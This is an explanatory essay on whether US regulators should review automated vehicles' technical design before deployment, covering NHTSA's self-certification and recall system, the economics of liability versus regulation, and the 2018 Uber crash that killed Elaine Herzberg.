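# Ex ante and ex post regulation of automated vehicles: should agencies examine technical design before deployment?

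## What US regulators check before and after a vehicle is sold

An automated vehicle is a car, van or truck in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Several American companies now run these vehicles as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, does not have to approve a robotaxi before it goes into service. If the car has an ordinary steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, a company can meet every federal standard and start taking fares without NHTSA reviewing the driving software. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, uses conventionally controlled cars in its commercial fleet, so it has not needed the kind of federal exemption that its rival Zoox obtained for a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals (Quartz, 2026).

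Ex ante regulation controls a product before its release, through standards, tests, permits and approvals. Ex post regulation controls it after release, usually after harm, through investigations, recalls, fines and lawsuits. American vehicle law relies mostly on ex post control, although Congress intended something close to the opposite when it wrote the law in 1966. That change explains much about how NHTSA treats self-driving cars today.

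### The Safety Act, step by step

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA writes Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are binding performance requirements for new vehicles and their equipment. The statute requires each standard to be practicable, to meet a need for safety and to be "stated in objective terms". Around January 2021, James Owens, who was then running NHTSA, interpreted the last condition to mean that anyone in the world with the right equipment could repeat the test and determine whether a given vehicle passes.

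The manufacturer must then certify to the dealer or distributor, at delivery, that the vehicle complies with all applicable standards. The certification clause, published on govinfo, forbids a company to issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading. No official countersigns the certificate. Owens contrasted this with "type approval", used in many countries, in which an authority must accept a vehicle type before anyone may sell it.

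NHTSA checks compliance once vehicles are on the market. It can request information from the manufacturer or obtain equipment and evaluate it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Complaints from owners, police reports and, since 2021, mandatory crash reports from companies with automated vehicles can lead to an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months. If NHTSA finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard, it can require a recall, in which the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy. For a software fault, the remedy may be an over-the-air update.

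The standards cover preventing crashes, protecting people during them and helping them survive afterwards. There are dozens, for equipment such as brakes, lights, mirrors, seat belts and airbags, and NHTSA credits them with saving 865,706 lives between 1968 and 2019. None of them tests whether a vehicle can drive. In its 2026 decision on Zoox's exemption, quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that "there are no performance requirements" for a system that replaces the human driver. The agency has begun work on such requirements, but for now a manufacturer's certificate covers the car and not how well its software drives.

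Bryant Walker Smith's *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* explains that, under the law on defects, the duty to recall applies to any vehicle whose design or manufacture creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the vehicle met every standard. Owens called this a common performance standard for everything on the road, and correctly argued that parts of a car without a specific standard are therefore still regulated. But engineers cannot test against "unreasonable risk" before release, and the agency generally applies it after something has gone wrong.

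The boundary between ex ante and ex post control is therefore blurrier than the terms suggest. A standard is an ex ante control because it binds the manufacturer before the first car leaves the factory, but regulators usually check whether the car meets it ex post. For example, Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, complied with all existing standards, and began commercial service in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened a formal audit only after that, in September 2026. The audit covers the technical data and processes behind the certificate, including whether Tesla had simply judged some standards inapplicable to a car with no driver. A Tesla executive quoted in Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) said the company had been open with NHTSA about its plans for years, and Owens described regular conversations with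 developers while their products are still in development. These conversations give the agency some early knowledge but no power to hold back a vehicle.

A recall is ex post regulation because it follows a failure. When the remedy is a software update, it also works as prevention, because it changes how every car in the fleet drives on all later trips.

### Three things an agency could examine

Proposals for earlier review often don't specify what the agency would review. It could review a vehicle's performance, such as how far it travels before it stops or whether it yields to a pedestrian on a test track. Existing standards mostly regulate performance. A brake test, for example, sets a required result, and the manufacturer decides how to achieve it.

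An agency could instead examine a developer's process for finding hazards, testing changes, and deciding that a release is ready. NHTSA has so far taken a voluntary approach to this. In its 2017 guidance, *A Vision for Safety*, it invited companies to publish safety self-assessments. By March 2026, 33 companies had provided one, 24 of them publicly, according to the Congressional Research Service. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* (July 2026) announced that the guidance it is preparing to replace the 2017 document will cover "safety management systems", the routines an organisation uses to find and control its own risks.

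Technical design is how the system senses, decides and acts. It includes whether a car relies on cameras alone, as Tesla's do, and what the software does with an object it cannot classify. A design review could in principle find a dangerous choice before it hurt anyone, whereas a performance test would find it only if the test included the right situation. But design review requires specialised staff and goes out of date quickly. NHTSA's earliest standards, which Congress had told it to adopt, were specific to particular designs and components. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), report that the agency found these standards laborious to defend and keep current. Performance results also go out of date. The Congressional Research Service notes that an updated automated system may drive differently from the version that built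 up the safety record.

### Who is driving, and where

NHTSA and most of the industry describe automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, the car may warn the driver or brake briefly in an emergency. Level 1 adds continuous help with either steering or speed. Level 2 combines the two, for example by keeping the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, but a human must supervise at all times. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance. At Level 3, which first appeared in a car on sale in 2021, the vehicle does the driving in limited conditions and asks the human to resume control when those conditions end. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its set conditions. A Level 5 vehicle, which nobody sells, would drive itself in all conditions. In its reports to Congress, NHTSA treats Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS), meaning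 hardware and software that do all the driving within their set conditions.

Product names do not reliably indicate a vehicle's automation level. Near the end of the Biden administration, Smith classified Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" as Level 2 because the company still told its drivers to watch the road.

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its developer designs it to drive. A robotaxi might be designed for the streets of central Phoenix but not for a snowbound motorway. The developer sets these limits itself, and no federal standard tests whether they are sensible or whether the vehicle stays within them. NHTSA has dealt with violations afterwards, and some of the recalls that the Congressional Research Service lists were for technology operating outside its limits.

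The move from Level 2 to an ADS matters for regulation because many federal vehicle standards assume a person in the driver's seat. In a talk reported in Zoldi's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison gave the example of brake rules that specify the force of a foot on a pedal. The division of responsibility between the federal government and the states rests on the same assumption. NHTSA regulates vehicles, while the states test and license drivers, write and enforce traffic law, register vehicles and set insurance rules. Software that drives a car is a vehicle component doing a driver's job, and neither federal nor state regulation was designed to examine it.

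States regulate some of what federal agencies leave open. By February 2026, 43 states had passed legislation on automated vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their rules differ on permits, commercial service and whether a backup driver must be aboard. Where a state requires a permit, it is the closest thing to ex ante approval that a robotaxi with ordinary controls needs in the United States.

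Federal law allows this because no federal standard yet specifies how an ADS must perform. Once a federal standard is in force, a state may regulate the same aspect of performance only with an identical standard. Smith points out that a future federal standard for automated driving could therefore displace some of the state rules. A weak one might leave less ex ante control in place than there is now. A jury in state court may also find a vehicle defective even though it complied with every federal standard, subject to two Supreme Court decisions that Smith considers hard to reconcile.

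The Department of Transportation proposed no change to this division in the national strategy it released in September 2026. According to Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, the strategy did describe a new link between the two sides, in that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. A police report of an illegal turn would then be useful to federal investigators as well.

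### How NHTSA came to depend on recalls

Congress passed the 1966 law unanimously, intending it to regulate vehicle safety in advance. Mashaw and Harfst describe an agency whose main task was to write rules that would force manufacturers to develop safety technology they would not otherwise have pursued, with cost a secondary concern. Congress added the power to order recalls almost as an afterthought.

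The courts undid that plan. Between 1968 and 1978 NHTSA lost six of the ten cases in which companies challenged its rules, including cases over antilock brakes and "passive restraints" such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. Judges wanted real-world evidence that the required technology was feasible. That evidence could not exist yet, because the statute let companies sue before anyone had tried to comply, and NHTSA was requiring the technology because few cars had it.

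Over roughly the same years, courts treated recalls differently, accepting that NHTSA could prove a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part. The agency did not need to identify the cause or show that anyone had been hurt. Even failures caused by owners' misuse, such as overloading the car, could count if the misuse was foreseeable.

Congress also pushed NHTSA away from rulemaking and toward recalls. The ruling against the passive-restraint rule left one device in place, an interlock that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Drivers hated the interlock, which appeared in 1974 models, and Congress banned it that year, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same amendments strengthened recalls by requiring free repairs for owners, doubling penalties and granting NHTSA subpoena power. Recalls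 rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, and rulemaking had largely stopped by the mid-1980s. When rulemaking resumed around the turn of the century, NHTSA mostly required equipment that manufacturers were already fitting or planning to fit, such as electronic stability control, so the industry had little reason to sue.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed this history at a Senate hearing in 2013, saying that the data do not support claims of a slowdown in rules and a surge in recalls. But the evidence favours Mashaw and Harfst for at least the early period, because NHTSA itself reported in 2004 that no major new standard had taken effect for passenger cars between 1974 and 1986.

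Owens explains the agency's caution differently. He argues that a standard needs a mature technology, because nobody can write an objective test for a design that is still changing. He gives the example of airbags, which NHTSA mandated without knowing enough about early versions. Many people, women in particular, died or were seriously injured because they sat too close when the airbag inflated. Mashaw and Harfst draw the opposite lesson from airbags, arguing that the long delay in requiring them, while the agency deferred to the industry's timetable, may well have led to more deaths. Both can be true, and regulators could make either error with automated driving. A premature rule could lock in the wrong design, while a late one leaves the public to find the faults.

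Mashaw and Harfst also doubt that recalls do much for safety. They cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, which attributed only 130, or 2.4 percent, to the condition of the vehicle and some 95 percent to driver error or the road. An econometric study by Yong-Kyun Bae and Hugo Benitez-Silva, however, estimates that a recall cuts accidents in the affected model by about ten percent on average. Both studies looked at cars driven by people. When an ADS misjudges a gap in traffic, the error is a fault in the vehicle, so the recall power covers it. Recalls can therefore do far more for the safety of robotaxis than for that of ordinary cars, provided that the agency learns of the fault and the company can fix it.

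## When economists favour checks before release and when liability afterwards

Recalls reach only the faults that NHTSA learns about, and lawsuits work only if injured people sue and can prove their case. Economists who study accidents have examined when such control after the fact is good enough and when a government should step in before anyone gets hurt. They usually assume that a company spends on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected losses. Liability, the duty to pay damages for harm, changes what the company stands to lose. Under regulation, the government tells the company what to do regardless of that calculation.

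The best-known analysis is by Steven Shavell of Harvard. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, whether it might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell thought societies were broadly right to leave typical accidents to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Self-driving cars are hard to classify this way because a car crash is a typical accident, but the risk comes from a complex technical system that one company controls across a whole fleet.

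### The four factors applied to self-driving developers

The strongest argument for liability is that the party creating a risk often knows more about it than a regulator does. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell gives the example of someone chopping down a tree in the backyard. No authority could know how likely the tree is to hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the decision to the owner and make them pay for any damage. A self-driving developer is in a similar position. It has the driving logs, simulations and records of near misses, and it employs the people who wrote the software. NHTSA has crash reports and whatever else it requests. An agency that wrote detailed design rules with only that information would probably get some of them badly wrong.

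Still, the agency knows something about these risks and could learn more. Shavell allows that a regulator may understand some technical risks better than the companies do. NHTSA receives crash reports from every developer, so it could notice a failure common to several fleets that each company had taken for a fluke. Shavell also assumes that the regulator lacks information. An agency would know more if it had the power to inspect driving systems and engineers able to understand them, and this is much of what supporters of design review are asking for.

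Liability deters a developer less when damages could exceed its assets, because no company can lose more than it owns. Waymo has Alphabet behind it, although courts do not automatically hold a parent company responsible for a subsidiary's debts. A start-up with a few dozen vans may own little besides its investors' cash, and one bad crash could use that up. Insurance can fill some of the gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which concerns developers of the most advanced AI, treats insurance as the channel through which liability operates in practice. An insurer has good reason to ask how the driving software works before agreeing to cover it, which would amount to a private ex ante check. It is less clear whether insurers can judge the answers, since driverless fleets have a short record of losses to learn from.

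Robotaxi companies seem less likely to escape suit than the defendants in the cases that worried Shavell, such as cancers that nobody can trace to a particular factory. The victim of a robotaxi crash generally knows whose car it was, and the car makes a full 3-D recording of the scene, as Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, points out. But proving that the car was defective may require expert witnesses and access to the developer's code and data. Templeton raises the possibility that litigation will become more expensive, because developers will fix each known cause with a wireless update and the next crash will have a new one. Somebody with a broken wrist may find that suing would cost more than they could win, and American courts have only begun to work out how to treat defects in driving software. Other harms are spread too thinly for anyone to sue, as when a stalled robotaxi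 blocks a street for half an hour and a hundred people each lose a little time.

These considerations favour regulation, but administrative cost mostly favours liability, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies along with careless ones. There are few enough robotaxi developers that a regulator could afford to review each of them once. But their software changes constantly, and requiring fresh approval for every update would be much more expensive. It would also keep safer vehicles off the road while they wait for approval.

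### How much leakage liability can tolerate

Listing the factors doesn't settle how they balance, and Shavell's companion paper addresses this with a simple model. A company spends *x* dollars on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the last, and an accident does harm *h*. The best outcome for society is the level of care that makes

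*x + p(x)h*

as small as possible. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

A company that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the probability that victims sue, and *y* is the value of the company's assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two expressions are the same and liability leads the company to take the right amount of care. Otherwise the company takes too little care. Even then, companies that could do more harm generally take more care, until the harm exceeds their assets.

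The regulator in the model avoids this leakage because a company must meet the standard before it may operate. But the regulator cannot observe how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, and the best single standard is the level of care that suits the average company. Companies likely to do less harm than average then spend too much on care, and those likely to do more spend too little.

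In Shavell's example, the potential harm from an accident ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard makes everyone spend $86.12 on care. Liability does better than this standard when companies own $80,000 and victims sue 90 percent of the time, and also when the figures are $70,000 and 65 percent. The standard does better only when they fall to $60,000 and 50 percent. These numbers have no bearing on real cars, but they suggest that liability can do better than a crude standard even when many victims don't sue and companies can't pay for the largest harms. A regulator able to set a different requirement for each developer would compare better with liability than the one in the model.

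### An invented example

Suppose a robotaxi company discovers that its cars sometimes misjudge cyclists at dusk. The case and its figures are invented. A fix would cost $30m and prevent 8 serious injuries, each causing $10m of harm. Avoiding that $80m of harm would leave society $50m better off, so the company ought to make the fix.

The company, however, compares the $30m with the damages it would otherwise pay. If victims recover in half of all cases, the fix saves it $40m in damages, and it goes ahead. If they recover in only 30 percent, the fix saves it $24m, and the company does better by leaving the fault alone. The threshold is 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 percent. If the fix cost $10m, the company would go ahead at any recovery rate above 12.5 percent, so weakening liability stops the more expensive fixes first.

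Limited assets can also remove a company's incentive to prevent harm, even if the courts work perfectly. A start-up with $25m in assets can lose no more than that, even if all eight victims win in full, so it has no financial reason to raise $30m for the fix.

An agency that understood the problem could order the fix, and the recovery rate would no longer matter. But if it misunderstood the problem, it might demand a measure that costs $50m and prevents two injuries, which amount to $20m of harm. Society would bear a net loss of $30m, and the fault that endangers cyclists may still be there.

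Whether the agency should intervene depends on the courts as well as its own competence. With recovery at 30 percent, the company would not make the fix on its own, so an order gains $50m if the agency is right and loses $30m if it is wrong. The order is worthwhile on average if the agency is right more than 37.5 percent of the time (this matches the earlier threshold only by coincidence). With recovery at 50 percent, the company would have made the fix anyway, so a correct order adds nothing and a mistaken one still wastes $30m.

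Another option requires less of the agency. Suppose a rule requires the company to preserve its driving data and give it to crash victims, which costs $1m and raises the recovery rate from 30 to 40 percent. The fix now saves the company $32m in damages, so the company makes it, even though nobody in government knows what the fix is. This ex ante transparency rule works entirely through ex post liability.

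In theory, courts could achieve the same result by multiplying damages. If only 30 percent of victims recovered damages, each of them would have to receive about $33m for a $10m injury. A judge would need to know the recovery rate to set that figure, and a small company couldn't pay it. Damages don't always fall short, either. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) concludes from earlier vehicle cases that manufacturers are right to worry about how much liability they face. A company that expected to pay $15m for every $10m injury might spend too much on some precautions, or keep a useful vehicle off the road.

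### Why liability and regulation can work together

Shavell's model also covers companies that must meet a standard and remain liable for any harm they do. Those that pose little risk do only what the standard requires, and the rest do more because they fear lawsuits. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of suit, the best standard falls from $86.12 to $70. When liability is weaker, the best standard is $76. In the example where liability is weakest, it adds nothing, and the standard stays at $86.12.

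In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that companies do not. If the danger is worse than companies think, the best joint standard rises to $81. If it is much milder, the regulator should set no standard, since fear of liability already makes companies careful enough. This suggests that NHTSA's view across all fleets is most useful when it reveals a hazard that developers are underestimating.

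Economists had mostly treated safety regulation and liability as substitutes. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that uncertainty about the legal standard can make them complements. They analysed negligence, the rule under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court considers proper. A company that can't predict how much care a court will require may overspend on safety to protect itself from an unlucky verdict, or underspend if more care would barely change its chances of losing. A regulatory minimum can correct the underspending, and, as in Shavell's model, it should be lower than the standard a regulator would choose if there were no lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, found that the argument needs one more assumption, but a mild one that barely weakens the practical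 conclusion.

This uncertainty is probably greater for driving software than for most products, because a developer choosing a design today does not know whether a court would compare it with a careful human driver, an average one, or a rival company's system. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* gives another reason to combine safety regulation with liability. When money only partly compensates victims, as with death or severe injury, and people can change how much they expose themselves to the risk, negligence liability alone is inefficient and the best policy may include both tools.

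Regulation in this role need not dictate a design. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only for harms that would never lead to a suit. For example, a small charge per robotaxi mile could cover the harm from blocked streets.

Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) conclude in *Regulation with Experimentation* that regulation should displace liability for activities that greatly benefit outsiders, because lawsuits would discourage those activities. Developers of automated vehicles could cite this, since a car that crashes less than a human driver also protects everyone around it. But the argument assumes that the car is safer. If that is still in question for a particular driving system, protecting its developer from lawsuits removes one of the pressures to make it safer.

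### Liability when every car drives itself

Shavell returned to the subject in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). He imagines a future in which all cars are fully automated, so driver fault no longer explains any crash. Many legal scholars want manufacturers to be strictly liable in such a world, paying for the harm their cars cause whether or not the cars were defective. Shavell argues that in collisions between two automated cars, this would leave the cars about as safe as they would be with no liability.

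In Shavell's example, two travellers, A and B, each lose $25,000 in a crash, so the crash costs society $50,000. Without liability, A will pay only for enough safety to guard against A's own $25,000 loss. Under strict liability, A's manufacturer pays B $25,000 and recovers the money from A through a charge per mile, while B's manufacturer compensates A. A still bears $25,000, so buyers demand no more safety than before, and they travel too many miles. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead. A would then pay $25,000 through the mileage charge and also bear a $25,000 loss, for a total equal to the full cost of the crash. Travellers would buy their own insurance against injury. The scheme gives both sides a motive to hide a crash, but Shavell expects the cars' electronic records to prevent this.

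This result applies only weakly to the robotaxis now on the road. The operator often owns the car, and the other party in a crash is usually a human driver, a cyclist or a pedestrian, who owes the operator nothing unless they were at fault. An operator that had to pay for everyone's injuries and repair its own car would already bear the whole cost of the crash. Shavell himself thinks that ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's own negligence, may give tolerably good incentives when one side causes the harm and the other suffers it.

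Shavell's comparison of strict liability with fault is more useful here. To decide whether a manufacturer was at fault, a court has to say what the manufacturer should have done, such as whether its sensors ought to detect black ice. Shavell doubts that courts could answer many such questions well, or even identify all the decisions that matter. Under strict liability they wouldn't need to, because a company that pays for all the harm has reason to find the worthwhile precautions itself. The best economic case for leaving design to the developer therefore relies on a form of liability that the United States does not generally apply to cars, because its product liability law currently requires a defect in most cases. Even Shavell, whose article is about liability, assumes that society will also want to regulate automated vehicles.

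### What the basic model leaves out

Shavell's 1983 model has a single moment of decision, and nobody learns anything afterwards, whereas real developers learn a great deal from putting cars on the road. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, a company pays for tests and decides whether to launch, and learning continues after the launch until enough bad news leads to withdrawal. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani conclude that any approval requirement should be lenient. That seems reasonable when a regulator can watch what happens and act on it quickly, though other road users are exposed to risk in the meantime.

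The choice between checks and liability also depends on how easily a bad decision can be reversed. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies activities whose harm becomes clear only once they are under way and which are then costly to undo. Driving software is comparatively easy to undo, because a company can update or park its whole fleet. But if experience showed that cameras alone were inadequate, a company might have to refit or scrap every car it had built. Examining technical design before release is therefore more useful for hardware than for the details of the code.

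The 2023 version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles), a paper on AI in general, found that neither an approval requirement nor compulsory testing was enough. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result, even where developers could not pay for all the harm, provided testing was cheap. Testing cars is often expensive because serious crashes are rare, so a meaningful road test takes a very large number of miles. In the May 2026 version, the regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then releases or withdraws the system based on the trial results. A tax equal to expected harm works less well because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what they believe. A state takes a similar staged approach when it allows testing with a backup driver first and paid rides without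 one later.

The model also leaves out consent, since it adds up the costs of care and harm regardless of who bears them. A passenger chooses to get into a robotaxi, but a cyclist next to it has no say. Damages may not make up for this, especially if the cyclist dies. Human drivers also put others at risk without their consent, but states test them before letting them drive alone, so checking a driver in advance is not new. This analogy supports a performance test more readily than an inspection of technical design, since an examiner judges learners by how they drive.

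The model also gives no value to public knowledge of how these cars work. Shavell sees it as an advantage of strict liability that no outsider has to understand the car. But a company can pay damages, correct the fault and keep the lesson to itself while its competitors' cars go on making the same mistake. In the invented example, if a rival fleet of the same size had the same blind spot for cyclists, publishing the discovery could prevent another 8 injuries, worth $80m, but the first company would receive none of that benefit. However, companies will spend less on finding faults if their competitors get the results for free. A confidential agency review would avoid that problem and might catch a dangerous design, but the public and the other developers would learn nothing from it unless the agency acted on what it saw.

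## The 2018 Uber crash and the argument for examining technical design

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. No public agency had examined the car's software before Uber began testing there. Federal investigators examined it closely afterwards, so the case is a rare chance to assess what an earlier review would have found.

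The crash was investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that determines the causes of accidents and makes recommendations but cannot write rules. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with eight radars, eleven cameras, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and its own automated driving system. Uber designed the system to do all the driving along a mapped 11.2-mile loop, with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber's cars had driven this loop about 50,000 times. The road was dry and lit by streetlights. Herzberg began crossing from the median, where there was no crosswalk, as the car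 approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph.

Uber's software tracked each object that the sensors detected, classified it as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", and predicted its path. The prediction combined the typical behaviour of that class, such as a car continuing along its lane, with the object's earlier positions. But each time the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions. The software had no typical behaviour for objects classed as "other", so it assumed they would stay where they were.

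The car first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB published the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
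| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, outside the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Throughout, Herzberg was walking from left to right, towards the car's lane. The software never predicted this path and never classified her as a pedestrian. Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian for long enough. Uber did expect its human operators to deal with jaywalkers.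 It trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, although no alert told her to. After the pause, the car would brake as hard as Uber's limits allowed only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking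 would have softened the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The pause probably mattered less than it seems to. The recorded speeds imply that avoiding Herzberg at the 1.2-second mark would have taken braking of roughly 0.85 g, which is above Uber's limit but below the 0.92 g that police found the car could manage on that road. If Uber had removed the pause but kept its limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. With the looser limit on sudden braking that Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. These rough estimates suggest that the collision itself came mainly from the failure to predict her path and that the braking rules mostly affected its severity, though a pedestrian's chance of survival is much higher at 20 mph than at 35 mph.

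The Volvo also had automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber designed its automated system to switch this off whenever the system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Two months after the crash, KJZZ (2018), a public radio station in Phoenix, reported that Raj Rajkumar, who researches autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected this kind of interference. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 at a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

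The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also criticised Uber for depending on her so heavily, because people are very poor at monitoring a machine that seldom fails. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, even though they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules in less than a year.

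### Who had checked the system, and who answered for it

No regulator had reviewed any of these choices. Arizona's 2015 executive order let companies test self-driving cars without applying to anyone. A new order, which the governor signed 17 days before the crash, required a written statement only from companies testing with nobody in the car, so Uber filed nothing. California already required a permit. The Volvo met every applicable federal standard with its emergency braking switched off, because no standard required such braking. Uber published its first voluntary safety self-assessment eight months after Herzberg's death. Uber's internal checks were also weak. The self-driving unit had no safety plan, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, was also its safety manager.

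The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. These findings carry no legal penalty. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, on undisclosed terms, so no jury considered whether the software was defective. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, the only party a court held responsible, was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

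The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads and to evaluate them. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added that NHTSA should "put safety first and technology advancement second". NHTSA (2020) declined in a letter, saying it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information from a safety perspective.

Owens was right that an examiner needs something to compare a design with, but review can be useful without an agreed score. After the crash, Pennsylvania began asking developers for a safety plan covering matters such as operator training and inattention. All six companies that applied had to supply more information before they received a permit. The state did not need a formula for safe driving to tell when an answer was incomplete. However, its permit was voluntary and mainly concerned how companies supervised their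 tests, which is easier to judge than software.

### Cooper and Levy's argument

*Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) used the crash to argue that regulators should be able to examine the technical design of automated vehicles. A. Feder Cooper was then a doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University, where Karen Levy taught in the information science department.

They argue that a self-driving car cannot make decisions that are both as accurate and as fast as possible, so its engineers have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. This trade-off affects safety and other public values, and if regulators treat it as a technical detail, manufacturers will settle it in private. They conclude that regulators need tools that reveal how each manufacturer has made the trade-off, both to write standards and to analyse crashes.

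The claim about accuracy and speed comes from the study of distributed systems, in which several computers hold different data and must communicate to agree on what is happening. Cooper and Levy borrow an analogy from that field, in which several photographers try to capture a sky full of migrating birds that is too wide for one picture. If they combine their pictures slowly, they can count every bird once, but if they rush, some birds may appear twice. A cash machine uses the slow approach because the balance has to be right. A social media site uses the fast one and sometimes shows comments in the wrong order.

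A car also has to combine the data from its cameras, radars and lidar into one picture, and the safest balance between speed and accuracy depends on where it is driving. On an empty country road, it may be safer to take time to establish whether a distant shape is a person, but in a city, an extra half-second could kill a jaywalker. Cooper and Levy therefore describe the trade-off as a dial that the car may need to turn as conditions change.

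This is true of any particular car, since its computer can do only a limited amount of work in a tenth of a second. But faster chips and better software improve both accuracy and speed, so a limit that suited one generation of cars could soon become outdated, as NHTSA's earliest design standards did.

### How well the argument fits the crash

Cooper and Levy write that the Uber car's sensors disagreed about whether a pedestrian was ahead, that the car failed to resolve the conflict for "over six seconds", and that the sensors agreed only when it was too late. Cooper, Levy and De Sa had given the same account in *Accuracy-Efficiency Trade-Offs and Accountability in Distributed ML Systems* (2021).

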